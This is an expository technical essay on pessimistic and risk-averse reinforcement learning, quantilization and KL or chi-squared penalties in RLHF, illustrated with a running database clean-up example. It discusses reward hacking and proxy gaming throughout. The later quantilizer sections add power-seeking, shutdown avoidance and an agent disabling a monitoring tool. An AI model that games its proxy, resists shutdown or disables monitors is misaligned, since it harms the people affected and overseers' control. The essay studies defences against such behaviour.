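In his thesis, Rigter uses the common terms "epistemic uncertainty" for the ambiguity in the database example and "aleatoric uncertainty" for the known chance. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of events themselves.

Suppose the company also has script C, which always earns exactly 0.45. Script A keeps its success rate of 0.60 as its record grows.

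| Runs of script A | Lower estimate | Average of the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0 |

The pessimistic agent prefers C at first and switches to A after about 45 runs. An agent that uses CVaR at q = 5% always prefers C, because it penalises A's noise no matter how well it knows the success rate. This holds for any q below about 73%.

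Rigter observes that ignoring aleatoric uncertainty is natural when a policy runs many times, because good and bad runs average out. If a failed run of script A only wastes a minute, the pessimistic agent is right to switch, but if a failed run loses an archive, later successful runs do not make up for the loss.

Neither agent would notice that its objective was wrong, for instance that it rewarded wiping the audit logs.

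### Caution about both at once

An agent that holds a probability distribution over models can apply a risk measure to its uncertainty about the model, to the randomness of outcomes within each model, or to both. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies an agent that calculates its expected reward in each model, then averages these values over the fraction of models where they are lowest. Hau and colleagues contrast this kind of objective with their own, which also applies the risk measure to the randomness within each model.

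Suppose the agent knows that deleting the first database has a 1% chance of disaster. For the second, it assigns 95% probability to a disaster rate of 0.8% and 5% to a rate of 4.8%, so the average is also 1%. At q = 5%, the risks of immediate deletion are as follows.

| What the agent minimises | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over models of the expected cost | 5.99 | 24.95 |
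| CVaR of the total cost | 100.8 | 100.8 |
| CVaR over models of the CVaR within each | 100.8 | 480 |

The first objective penalizes only uncertainty about the model. The second penalizes chance, but gives the two databases the same risk because it depends only on the average disaster rate. The third penalizes both, though a risk of 480 is close to the worst case. If the entropic measure replaces CVaR, the last two objectives are the same.

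Uncertainty about the model affects the CVaR of the total reward more when the same model governs many steps. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total reward of an agent that updates its beliefs as it acts. They prove that the adversary splits its budget of 1/q between uncertainty about which model is correct and chance within each model. At q = 5%, the budget is 20, so the adversary could make a bad model four times as likely and a bad run of events within that model five times as likely.

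In one of Rigter and colleagues' experiments, an agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning a round, but its prior has a mean of 10/11. If the chance were exactly 10/11, the agent would lose six bets in a row about once in 1.8 million games. Under the prior, this happens in about 1.9% of games, because a low chance of winning would apply to all six rounds. An agent that planned with the average model at q = 3% finished with nothing in its worst 3% of games. Rigter and colleagues' agent finished with 9.98 in its worst 3%, because it hardly bet. An agent that maximised expected reward averaged 59.36 over all games, but it also finished with nothing in its worst 3%.

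A second experiment used a simulated car on roads of unknown speed. Their agent scored an average of 23.5 on the worst 3% of trips, compared with 5.6 for an agent that maximised expected reward. Over all trips, their agent's average was lower, at 29.6 compared with 50.2.

The agent chooses actions by searching a game that extends the 2015 method of Chow, Tamar and colleagues. The extension has the same error that Hau, Delage and colleagues found in that method in 2023, because a world with a known model is a special case of the game. The measured scores remain valid, but solving the game exactly would not always give the policy with the best CVaR.

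#### One risk measure for an offline agent

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use a single risk measure both to keep an offline agent close to its logged data and to make it averse to outcomes that vary by chance. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains several neural networks on the log to predict what each action will do. For each simulated action, it draws possible next states from the networks, makes those with low value more likely, and trains the policy on the result. Where the log has few records, the networks' predictions differ, so the simulated results vary widely and the agent learns to avoid those situations.

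Suppose each network predicts a bell curve with standard deviation σ_A for the next state, and the centres of these curves vary between networks with standard deviation σ_E. If value changes by one unit per unit of state, CVaR is the expected value minus a multiple of √(σ_E² + σ_A²), and at q = 10% that multiple is about 1.75. With σ_E = 3 and σ_A = 4, the agent subtracts about 8.8. If it knew the model perfectly, σ_E would be 0 and it would still subtract about 7.0.

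The formula applies when the networks disagree about where the next state will be. If they disagree only about the probability of a yes-or-no disaster, 1R2R averages their probabilities and treats the company's two databases alike, as in the middle row of the table. A single q also sets the agent's caution about both known and unknown odds, so a designer can't make the agent accept known odds while avoiding unknown ones.

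Rigter and colleagues tested the algorithm on a task where an agent must exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. They compared it with RAMBO, a method from the same thesis that is pessimistic about the model but neutral about chance. The table also includes a version of 1R2R with only one network, which cannot detect disagreement between networks.

| Method | Worst 10% of currency runs | All currency runs |
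|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 |
| 1R2R with one network | 61.3 | 80.1 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 |

Here, almost all the protection came from caution about chance, which pessimism about the model did not provide. In a simulation of HIV treatment, however, RAMBO scored 52.5 in the worst tenth of runs, close to 1R2R's 53.9. Rigter and colleagues tuned both methods by testing them in the real task, which a company with only logged data could not do.

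### When optimism does as well

The bound for pessimistic agents does not prove that other agents do worse. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study rules that pick the action with the highest value of

recorded average + α/√n.

The pessimistic choice between scripts A and B used α = −1. With α = 0 the agent chooses by the averages, and with α = 1 it is optimistic and scores script B at 1.25. Xiao and colleagues prove that for every α in a certain range around zero, the worst-case expected loss is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest records, and no rule can evaluate script B well from only four runs.

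No agent does best on every problem either. If script B's true success rate is 0.75, the pessimistic agent loses 0.15 by choosing A. If it is 0.40, the other two lose 0.20 by choosing B. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule stays within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. Pessimism does well when the log has many records of at least one good action, as a log produced by competent staff would. Optimism does well when the log has many records of every bad action and few of the good ones.

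The first situation is much more common if the actions with many records are chosen at random. With ten actions, five of which have many records, pessimism has the better bound for at least 251 of the 252 possible choices of those five. With two actions, one of which has many records, pessimism is guaranteed the better bound for only one of the two possible choices.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion that favours pessimism. They divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, for someone who already knows which action is best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of records. For the optimistic rule and for plain averages, it can exceed any such limit. But the pessimistic agent's own bound also depends on how hard the best action's value is to estimate, so the argument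 is close to circular. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as only a characterisation of pessimism.

In these theorems, a missed improvement and a harm are equal losses. A company that fears harm more than a missed improvement has a simpler reason to be pessimistic. As long as the margins hold, the chosen script is at least as good as its lower estimate, whereas an optimistic agent's choice has no comparable guarantee.

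### Avoiding what has never happened before

All of these agents need either records of an action or a list of models that contains the danger. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids dangers its designers never thought of. The agent starts with a prior over a countable class of world models, which can include all computable ones, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

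Pessimism discourages exploration, so a mentor sometimes acts for the agent. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever the pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a sufficiently simple program can recognise from the agent's history and latest action. The agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor picks the action, with probability at least

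1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

where w_E is the prior probability of one particular world. This world is identical to the true one until E happens, and then gives no reward ever again.

Until E happens, this world predicts everything as well as the true one, so data cannot count against it. If β is close enough to 1, this world remains among the models that the agent considers. Causing E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. This protection does not require anyone to have described E in advance, and it does not weaken as data accumulate. For example, if nobody has deleted a database that the payroll program depends on, the agent is unlikely to be the first to do so, even if it never learns that the program exists.

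A useful guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w_E is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, β has to be 0.99999999. The theorem also covers unprecedented good events, so the agent leaves every new idea to its mentor. The theorem does not protect against the agent repeating a disaster that the mentor has already caused.

The proofs assume that the agent's model classes contain the true world and the mentor's policy, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. The performance results hold only in the limit, and no computer could run the agent with a large model class. Cohen and Hutter note that no algorithm can guarantee a limited loss in every such environment, because some environments contain traps from which an agent can never recover. Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent, whose prior allows for very large losses, has a similar guarantee without taking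 a worst case over models.

If a simple enough program can recognise actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one tends to zero as β approaches 1. But the agent does not become a copy of the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

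## Does quantilization follow from the same mathematics?

A quantilizer stays closer to trusted behaviour than Cohen and Hutter's agent because it picks its action at random from the best actions a trusted source might have taken. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in 2015 as a safeguard against flawed objectives. MIRI's *New paper* gives the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

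The designer supplies a base distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one, and a proxy reward R. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the probability in D, and draws one of these in proportion to its probability under D. At q = 100% the agent imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions with nonzero probability under D.

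Suppose the company's staff would clean up a database using one of 1,000 equally likely plans, which free 1, 2, 3, ..., 1,000 gigabytes. The company scores its agent on space freed. The plan that frees 1,000 gigabytes also wipes the audit logs, which does 1,000 units of harm that the proxy does not measure. The other plans do no harm. The staff's expected harm is then 1 and a maximiser's is 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the 100 plans that free the most space, so its expected harm is 10. It frees 950.5 gigabytes on average, compared with 500.5 for the staff.

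### Two theorems

Taylor assumes that the true value of an action is R(a) − C(a), where the hidden harm C(a) is never negative. Nobody knows C, but the designer trusts that the average harm under D is at most some number k.

The first theorem limits the harm. A quantilizer's distribution Q never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, so

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ D(a)C(a)/q = E_D[C]/q ≤ k/q.

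At q = 10% the agent does at most ten times the base level of harm, and at q = 1% at most a hundred times. The audit log example is the worst possible case, because all the harm comes from a plan that the agent keeps.

The second theorem shows that no rule with the same guarantee earns more proxy reward. Suppose a rule S keeps harm to at most 1/q times the base level for every possible C. This includes any C that assigns harm to only a single action a, and for that C the guarantee requires S(a) ≤ D(a)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so S has the same limit as the quantilizer. Proxy reward is highest under that limit when the best action gets as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is quantilization.

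The agent could also discard the very top plans, which look the most suspicious, and draw from those that free 851 to 950 gigabytes, for example. In Taylor's setting, this lowers the average to 900.5 gigabytes and leaves the guarantee at ten times the base harm, because the hidden harm could just as well lie in that range. Discarding the top plans makes sense only if the designer knows something more, such as that the proxy's errors grow quickly near the top.

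### The CVaR envelope with the roles changed

The limit Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q also defines the risk envelope of CVaR, with actions in place of outcomes and D as the reference distribution. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows, just as CVaR's adversary does with the worst outcomes. If we treat freed space as a loss, the quantilizer's average of 950.5 gigabytes equals the CVaR, at q = 10%, of the space that the staff free.

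But here the agent picks from the set, and picks the distribution that is best by the proxy, which on its own would be optimism. The caution comes from an adversary who chooses the harm function. Vanessa Kosoy, who extended quantilization in 2018, wrote it as a zero-sum game in which the agent seeks

the maximum over S of the minimum over C of E_S[R − C],

where C is never negative and its average under D is at most k. The adversary does best by putting all the harm on one action. The budget k allows a harm of k/D(a) there, which the agent incurs with probability S(a). The adversary therefore picks the action with the largest density ratio, and the agent is left with

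E_S[R] − k · max S(a)/D(a) = E_S[R] − k · exp D∞(S‖D).

Here D∞, the Rényi divergence of infinite order, is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For a given largest ratio, a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward, so the game's solution is a quantilizer, and k determines its q. The table shows the choice for k = 1 if a gigabyte counts as much as one unit of harm.

| Plans the agent draws from | q | Average space freed | Highest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
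|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Best 100 | 10% | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Best 45 | 4.5% | 978 | 22.2 | 955.8 |
| Best 10 | 1% | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Best plan only | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The guaranteed value peaks at 45 plans. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar "hacking threshold" for language models, past which selecting harder on a proxy lowers the true reward.

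So quantilization does minimise a coherent risk measure, though an unusual one in which the uncertain outcome is the harm function C. Each rule S has an expected cost E_S[C − R] under each C, and the agent chooses the rule whose largest expected cost is smallest. That largest cost is the worst-case risk measure. A designer who builds hypotheses about what the company wants into each outcome has to think of them first, whereas quantilization allows for every such hypothesis whose implied harm is small on average under D. For example, if staff rarely delete a database that other programs still read, the agent will do so at most 1/q times as often, even if nobody has told it that the payroll program exists.

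The limit on average harm, however, comes entirely from the designer's trust in D, not from the coherence axioms. A designer who accepts every axiom but has no trusted distribution cannot derive a quantilizer from them.

### Why the agent has to randomise

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a determined search for an extreme apple may find the rotten one. The comparison works because the apple was already rotten before anyone picked.

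If the adversary could see the chosen plan first, it would put all the harm on that plan. That harm is k/D(a), or 1,000 for every plan in the example, so spreading the choices across plans would not reduce the expected harm. Even an agent that copied the staff exactly would have an expected harm of 1,000. The guarantee requires the harm to be set before the agent's choice is known. This is usually true of a forgotten dependency or a mistake in the proxy, but not of a hacker who watches the agent and reacts or who can predict its random numbers.

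An agent that always picks the same plan is just as exposed, because the adversary knows which plan it will pick. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that many ways of combining imitation with optimisation have this problem. Suppose an agent picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to human demonstrations. If the actions form a continuum, that action has probability zero under D, so its hidden harm can be arbitrarily large without changing the average.

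Randomising also helped with Ellsberg's bets on red and yellow, where the odds were unknown. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) studied a player who blocks parts of a network and found that randomised plans lowered the worst-case CVaR by an average of 4.67% at one high level of ambiguity. The gain for a quantilizer can be far larger, because its adversary can concentrate all the harm on one action. In the table, randomising over 45 plans reduces the highest expected harm from 1,000 to 22.2.

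A single pessimistic belief about the proxy cannot replace the random draw. In the example, the adversary's best fixed harm function lowers every score above 955.8 to 955.8, which uses the adversary's entire budget. An agent certain of this function would be indifferent between the best 45 plans, so it could wipe the audit logs every time.

The agent is also risk-neutral about the randomness in its own choice of action. It treats a 1% chance of 1,000 units of harm as equivalent to 10 units, although the CVaR of that harm at 5% is 200. Ana, who could not tolerate the risk of losing the records even if she knew the odds, would need to add a risk measure.

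### When imitating or maximising is better

Taylor's theorems assume that the proxy leaves out only harms. Carey lets the hidden part of the reward be positive as well, and assumes only that its average under D is at least −k.

If hidden benefits are at most c per action, some quantilizer still has the best guarantee, which is

E_Q[R] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

With k = 1, c = 1 and q = 10%, even small benefits raise the possible loss from 10 to 19, because benefits in the plans the agent ignores can offset extra harm in the plans it keeps when all plans are averaged.

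If hidden benefits are unlimited but no action does more than a fixed amount of hidden harm, either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee. If that amount is 100, the maximiser is guaranteed 1,000 − 100 = 900 and imitation is guaranteed 499.5. The 10% quantilizer is guaranteed only 850.5, because all 100 of its plans could do the full harm while hidden benefits in the other 900 keep the average up.

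If hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose the plan that frees the least space has a hidden benefit of 1,000,000 and the one that frees the most has a hidden harm of 1,001,000. The staff's average hidden reward is still −1, so they look safe, but the quantilizer's average is −10,010. Taylor recognised this weakness, and MIRI warns in its summary that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This is unlikely to matter for routine database work, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that sets policy or directs research, where ordinary decisions can have large unintended effects.

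Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that can easily be gamed. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the human runs that scored best on the proxy, out of 901 runs for the car task, 3,835 for the robot task and 380 for pinball.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitating all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not finish | Somewhat worse |
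| Move a hopping robot forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 1%, little different at higher q |
| Video pinball without a known trick | Game score | Used the trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task. This did not match the theory, which gave the quantilizers a guarantee only in Pinball because it was the one task where the hidden reward was never positive.

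Carey notes that the agents only approximate quantilizers, because they learn from a sample of runs and copy it imperfectly. A shortage of data may explain much of the result, since the best 1% is about 38 runs for the robot and about four games for pinball. The one clear success also used a value of q outside the 12.5% to 50% range given in the paper's methods section. The experiments are good evidence against maximising these proxies, but weak evidence that quantilizing is worth the extra effort when imitation is available.

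### Harm that builds up over many decisions

The guarantee covers only one draw. An agent that quantilizes ten clean-ups separately at q = 10% can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as the staff to choose a particular sequence of ten plans. Nested CVaR compounds in the same way.

This is not a problem if the harms add up, because each clean-up does at most ten times the staff's harm, so the total is also at most ten times theirs. But suppose the company keeps a copy of an archive in each of ten databases, and in each clean-up the top tenth of the plans delete that database's copy. Staff who choose independently would lose all ten copies about once in ten billion attempts. The quantilizer would lose them every time, even though staff make each individual deletion in one clean-up out of ten.

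The agent can instead quantilize the whole job, treating each combination of ten plans as one action. The ratio for the full sequence then stays at 10, so the agent loses all the copies at most once in a billion attempts. But most of the benefit disappears, because a combination can be in the top tenth overall with plans that are only slightly better than average. The agent frees about 6,600 gigabytes across the ten databases, compared with 9,505 when it quantilizes them separately and 5,005 for the staff.

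Kosoy's extension to Markov decision processes lies between these two. It assumes that hidden harm adds up over the states the agent visits, with later visits discounted. The penalty then depends on how the share of time the agent spends in each state compares with the base policy's share, taking the largest ratio across states. If staff spend 1% of their time logged in as administrators, a maximum ratio of 10 lets the agent spend up to 10% of its time that way. The solution is no longer a random draw from a top share, because no policy can achieve some of the distributions over states. But with a fixed discount factor, the agent only needs to consider its current state, and an algorithm can find its policy in polynomial time.

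This version can handle the lost archive example if the state records how many copies remain. Staff almost never reach the state "no copies left", so the agent cannot spend much time there either. As with the budget methods for CVaR, the designer has to know which part of the history to record.

### Finding a base distribution to trust

This protection depends on D being safe. If each of the 100 highest-scoring plans in the example wiped the audit logs, the staff's expected harm would be 100, and a quantilizer with q = 10% would wipe the logs every time, as a maximiser would. The quantilizer's expected harm would be 1,000, ten times the staff's, so the theorem would still hold but would offer no protection.

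A proxy can also overrate something people do all the time. In a small numerical model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the base distribution earns a true reward of about 0.31, and the proxy's largest error is on a common output. Selecting outputs by the proxy lowers the true reward from the start. Even a method that can make only limited changes ends with a true reward of about 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87.

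A language model trained on human text seems a natural source of D, and prompting it then resembles quantilization. Conditioning on a prompt that has probability q under D makes any continuation at most 1/q times as likely as before. Carey observes in a short note that this guarantee is very weak, because q is the chance that a human would have written the prompt. If that chance is one in a billion, the text could be up to a billion times as harmful as typical human writing.

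Quantilizing on purpose has a similar problem with hard tasks. If people solve a problem in one attempt out of 10,000, an agent that always solves it needs a q of 0.01% or less, and the harm bound is then at least 10,000 times the base level. The agent can reliably repeat rare human successes, but it loses the guarantee if it reliably does things people never do. It also needs roughly 1/q samples to find one action in the top q fraction, which is about 10 samples when q is 10% and a million when q is one in a million.

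A learned copy of human behaviour adds errors of its own. If staff never format the main server but the copy does so once in 100,000 clean-ups, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% could do it once in a hundred clean-ups. The bound on the quantilizer's expected harm is a multiple of the copy's expected harm, which nobody has measured. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design that could be built.

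Embedded Agency adds that people may be tempted to lower q because doing so seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the example with 1,000 plans, lowering q from 10% to 1% raises the space freed from 950.5 to 995.5 gigabytes and the expected harm from 10 to 100. The company sees the extra space on every report, but it sees the harm only when the agent wipes the logs.

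#### Doing without human demonstrations

A designer with no human data could make every option equally likely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, for example because standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor. The paper proves that if any pattern of errors is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent. Some assumption about the errors is therefore necessary, and the paper assumes a limit on how many states are corrupt.

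Suppose there are 10,000 states, of which at most 100 are corrupt and at least 1,000 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. A quantilizer that can reach any state and stay there picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least 0.9. In the worst case, 1,000 of these are good and 100 are worthless, so its average true reward is at least about 0.82. A maximiser could settle in a corrupt state and get no true reward. With 1,000 corrupt states, the quantilizer's worst-case average falls to 0.45. Everitt and colleagues stress that the method helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

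Quantilizers with a uniform base distribution also face the objection that they still seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) classifies them as retargetable, meaning that a change of objective easily redirects them. If most outcomes are available only to an agent that keeps running, most objectives give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose nine of ten outcomes require the agent to stay on and the tenth is shutdown. A maximiser avoids shutdown under 90% of the possible rankings of the ten. A quantilizer with q = 20% draws from the top two, so it never chooses shutdown under 80% of the rankings, which is little improvement.

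Using a base distribution in which people seldom resist being switched off answers the argument from counting outcomes. MIRI makes the same point about seizing resources, which a quantilizer is less likely to do if its base distribution gives such plans low probability. If staff would disable a monitoring tool once in 10,000 jobs, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most once in 100. This only limits the behaviour, though, and the agent will disable the tool as often as the limit allows if doing so raises its score.

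A related objection, from Embedded Agency, is that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or creates new agents. MIRI again answers that the agent will rarely delegate to a maximiser if the base distribution makes that unusual. This is doubtful for software work, because engineers routinely write optimisers. A script that searches for the settings that free the most disk space is ordinary staff work, and writing one would score well enough to be among the plans the quantilizer keeps. The bound would still hold, but k would have to include any harm such scripts do when staff run them.

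## How much protection does a penalty for leaving a trusted policy give?

A quantilizer puts a hard limit on how much more likely any action can become. Developers of language models usually apply a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then tune the language model to score well on it. A language model tuned on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that RLHF therefore typically includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, often the same model before this stage of tuning. The tuned policy Q maximises

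E_Q[R] − β · KL(Q‖D),

where D is the reference policy's distribution over responses, R is the learned reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The entropic measure's adversary solves this same problem, with R as the cost and θ = 1/β. The best policy therefore multiplies each action's probability under D by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Its score is the entropic measure of R, β log E_D[exp(R/β)].

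In the clean-up example, the staff are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, which free 1 to 1,000 gigabytes. The plan that frees the most also wipes the audit logs and does 1,000 units of harm. With β = 100 gigabytes, the tuned agent frees 900.5 gigabytes on average and wipes the logs about 1% of the time, ten times as often as the staff. The quantilizer with q = 10% also wipes the logs about 1% of the time, but frees 950.5 gigabytes on average.

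### An adversary who alters the reward

Two papers, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), show that a policy trained with such a penalty is also the best defence against an adversary who can change the reward within certain limits. For the KL penalty, the limits follow from the best policy's score, which no other policy can exceed. With a hidden harm C in place of R, this gives

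E_Q[C] ≤ β · KL(Q‖D) + β log E_D[exp(C/β)].

If the adversary may only choose harms for which E_D[exp(C/β)] ≤ 1, the last term is zero or less, and the expected harm is at most β · KL(Q‖D). The harm C = β log(Q/D) reaches this limit. So

E_Q[R] − β · KL(Q‖D) = the minimum of E_Q[R − C] over all C with E_D[exp(C/β)] ≤ 1.

Föllmer and Schied's supervisor uses the same condition, with θ = 1/β, to decide which losses are acceptable. A developer who adds a KL penalty is therefore preparing for every hidden harm that this supervisor would accept from the reference policy. Such a harm averages zero or less under D, so the adversary must offset harm in some actions with hidden benefits in others.

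*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* tested the idea by training simulated robots on altered rewards and scoring them on the true ones. In a running task, some regularisation (here a bonus for random behaviour) gave better results than none, but too much made them worse.

### Three limits on hidden harm

If D is safe on average, how much harm Q can do depends on what the designer limits. The two policies are related by E_Q[C] = E_D[wC], where w is the density ratio Q/D.

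If w is at most 1/q and C is never negative, then E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C]/q. This is the quantilizer's guarantee, and it only requires C to have a finite mean under D.

The chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_D[(w − 1)²], is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1. Since w averages 1 under D, the extra harm E_Q[C] − E_D[C] equals E_D[(w − 1)(C − E_D[C])], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

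E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C] + √(χ² · Var_D C).

This requires a finite variance.

For a limit on KL divergence, the inequality from the adversary's problem gives, for every θ > 0,

E_Q[C] ≤ (1/θ) log E_D[exp(θC)] + KL(Q‖D)/θ.

This requires E_D[exp(θC)] to be finite for some θ, a much stronger condition, because the exponential gives enormous weight to large harms.

Any policy with density ratios of at most 10 has a χ² of at most 9 and a KL divergence of at most log 10, about 2.3. The converse is false, so the KL limit allows many more policies. The table shows the most harm each limit allows in the audit log example, where the staff's expected harm is 1.

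| Limit on the agent | Needed from the harm C under D | Highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | finite mean | 10 |
| χ² at most 9 | finite variance | 95.8 |
| KL at most log 10 | finite exponential moment | about 432 |

### When the KL limit fails

Suppose instead that the harm of a randomly chosen staff plan exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t from 1 upwards. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, so a density ratio of at most 10 keeps expected harm below 15, and the chi-squared formula lowers this to 4.1. But E_D[exp(θC)] is infinite for every θ above zero. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and the KL limit gives no protection against it. An agent can leave D almost unchanged and raise only the probability of harms above some threshold:

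| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it under D | Chance under Q | KL | χ² | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 | about 10,000 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | about 100,000 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | about 1,000,000 | 16.5 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the harm stays at eleven times the staff's level. The harm also has no upper limit. If Q exceeds 100 million once in 100,000 jobs, the expected harm is about 1,500 and the KL divergence is about 0.0004.

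Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use this construction for a proxy equal to true utility plus an error. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. When true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference policy, because nearly all of the extra reward is error. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the term E_D[exp(R/β)] in the entropic formula is infinite for every β, so the tuning objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might still end at a better policy.

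They also study an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected utility falls back to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. So a quantilizer with a very small q could also lose all its benefit over the reference policy, although its limit on harm still holds.

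The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough raises expected utility as high as one likes. This can fail without independence. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true utility has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has an error with a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but a very high proxy score almost always comes from an action with utility between −1 and 1 and a large error. As the minimum proxy score required of an action rises, expected utility levels off at 1 (the paper gives 0).

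### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose a proxy: it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. They assume a correlation r between the two under the base policy. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy, the proxy is r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated part. The chi-squared bound says that Q can raise the unrelated part by at most √χ², so

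true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

In the audit log example, the correlation is about 0.994, since the proxy is wrong about only one plan in 1,000. For the quantilizer with q = 10%, the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 357 over the staff, and the actual improvement is 441. A maximiser has a χ² of 999. The formula allows a loss of up to 501 and the actual loss is 499.5, so even a correlation this high gives almost no protection against strong optimisation.

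Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalties in five environments, using the best penalty strength for each. In RLHF, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, the starting model scored 16.37, and tuning without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Tuning with the usual KL penalty gave 16.81, and a chi-squared penalty gave a slightly higher score of 16.94.

What the penalty measured mattered more in a simulation of insulin treatment:

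| Glucose monitoring | True reward, thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for agents that work over many steps.

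#### Why the chi-squared penalty is pessimistic

A reward model is usually accurate on responses like those it was trained on. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that its average error under a new policy is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error under D, where χ² is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from D. Subtracting a chi-squared penalty therefore works like the margin a pessimistic offline agent subtracts, which grows where data are scarce.

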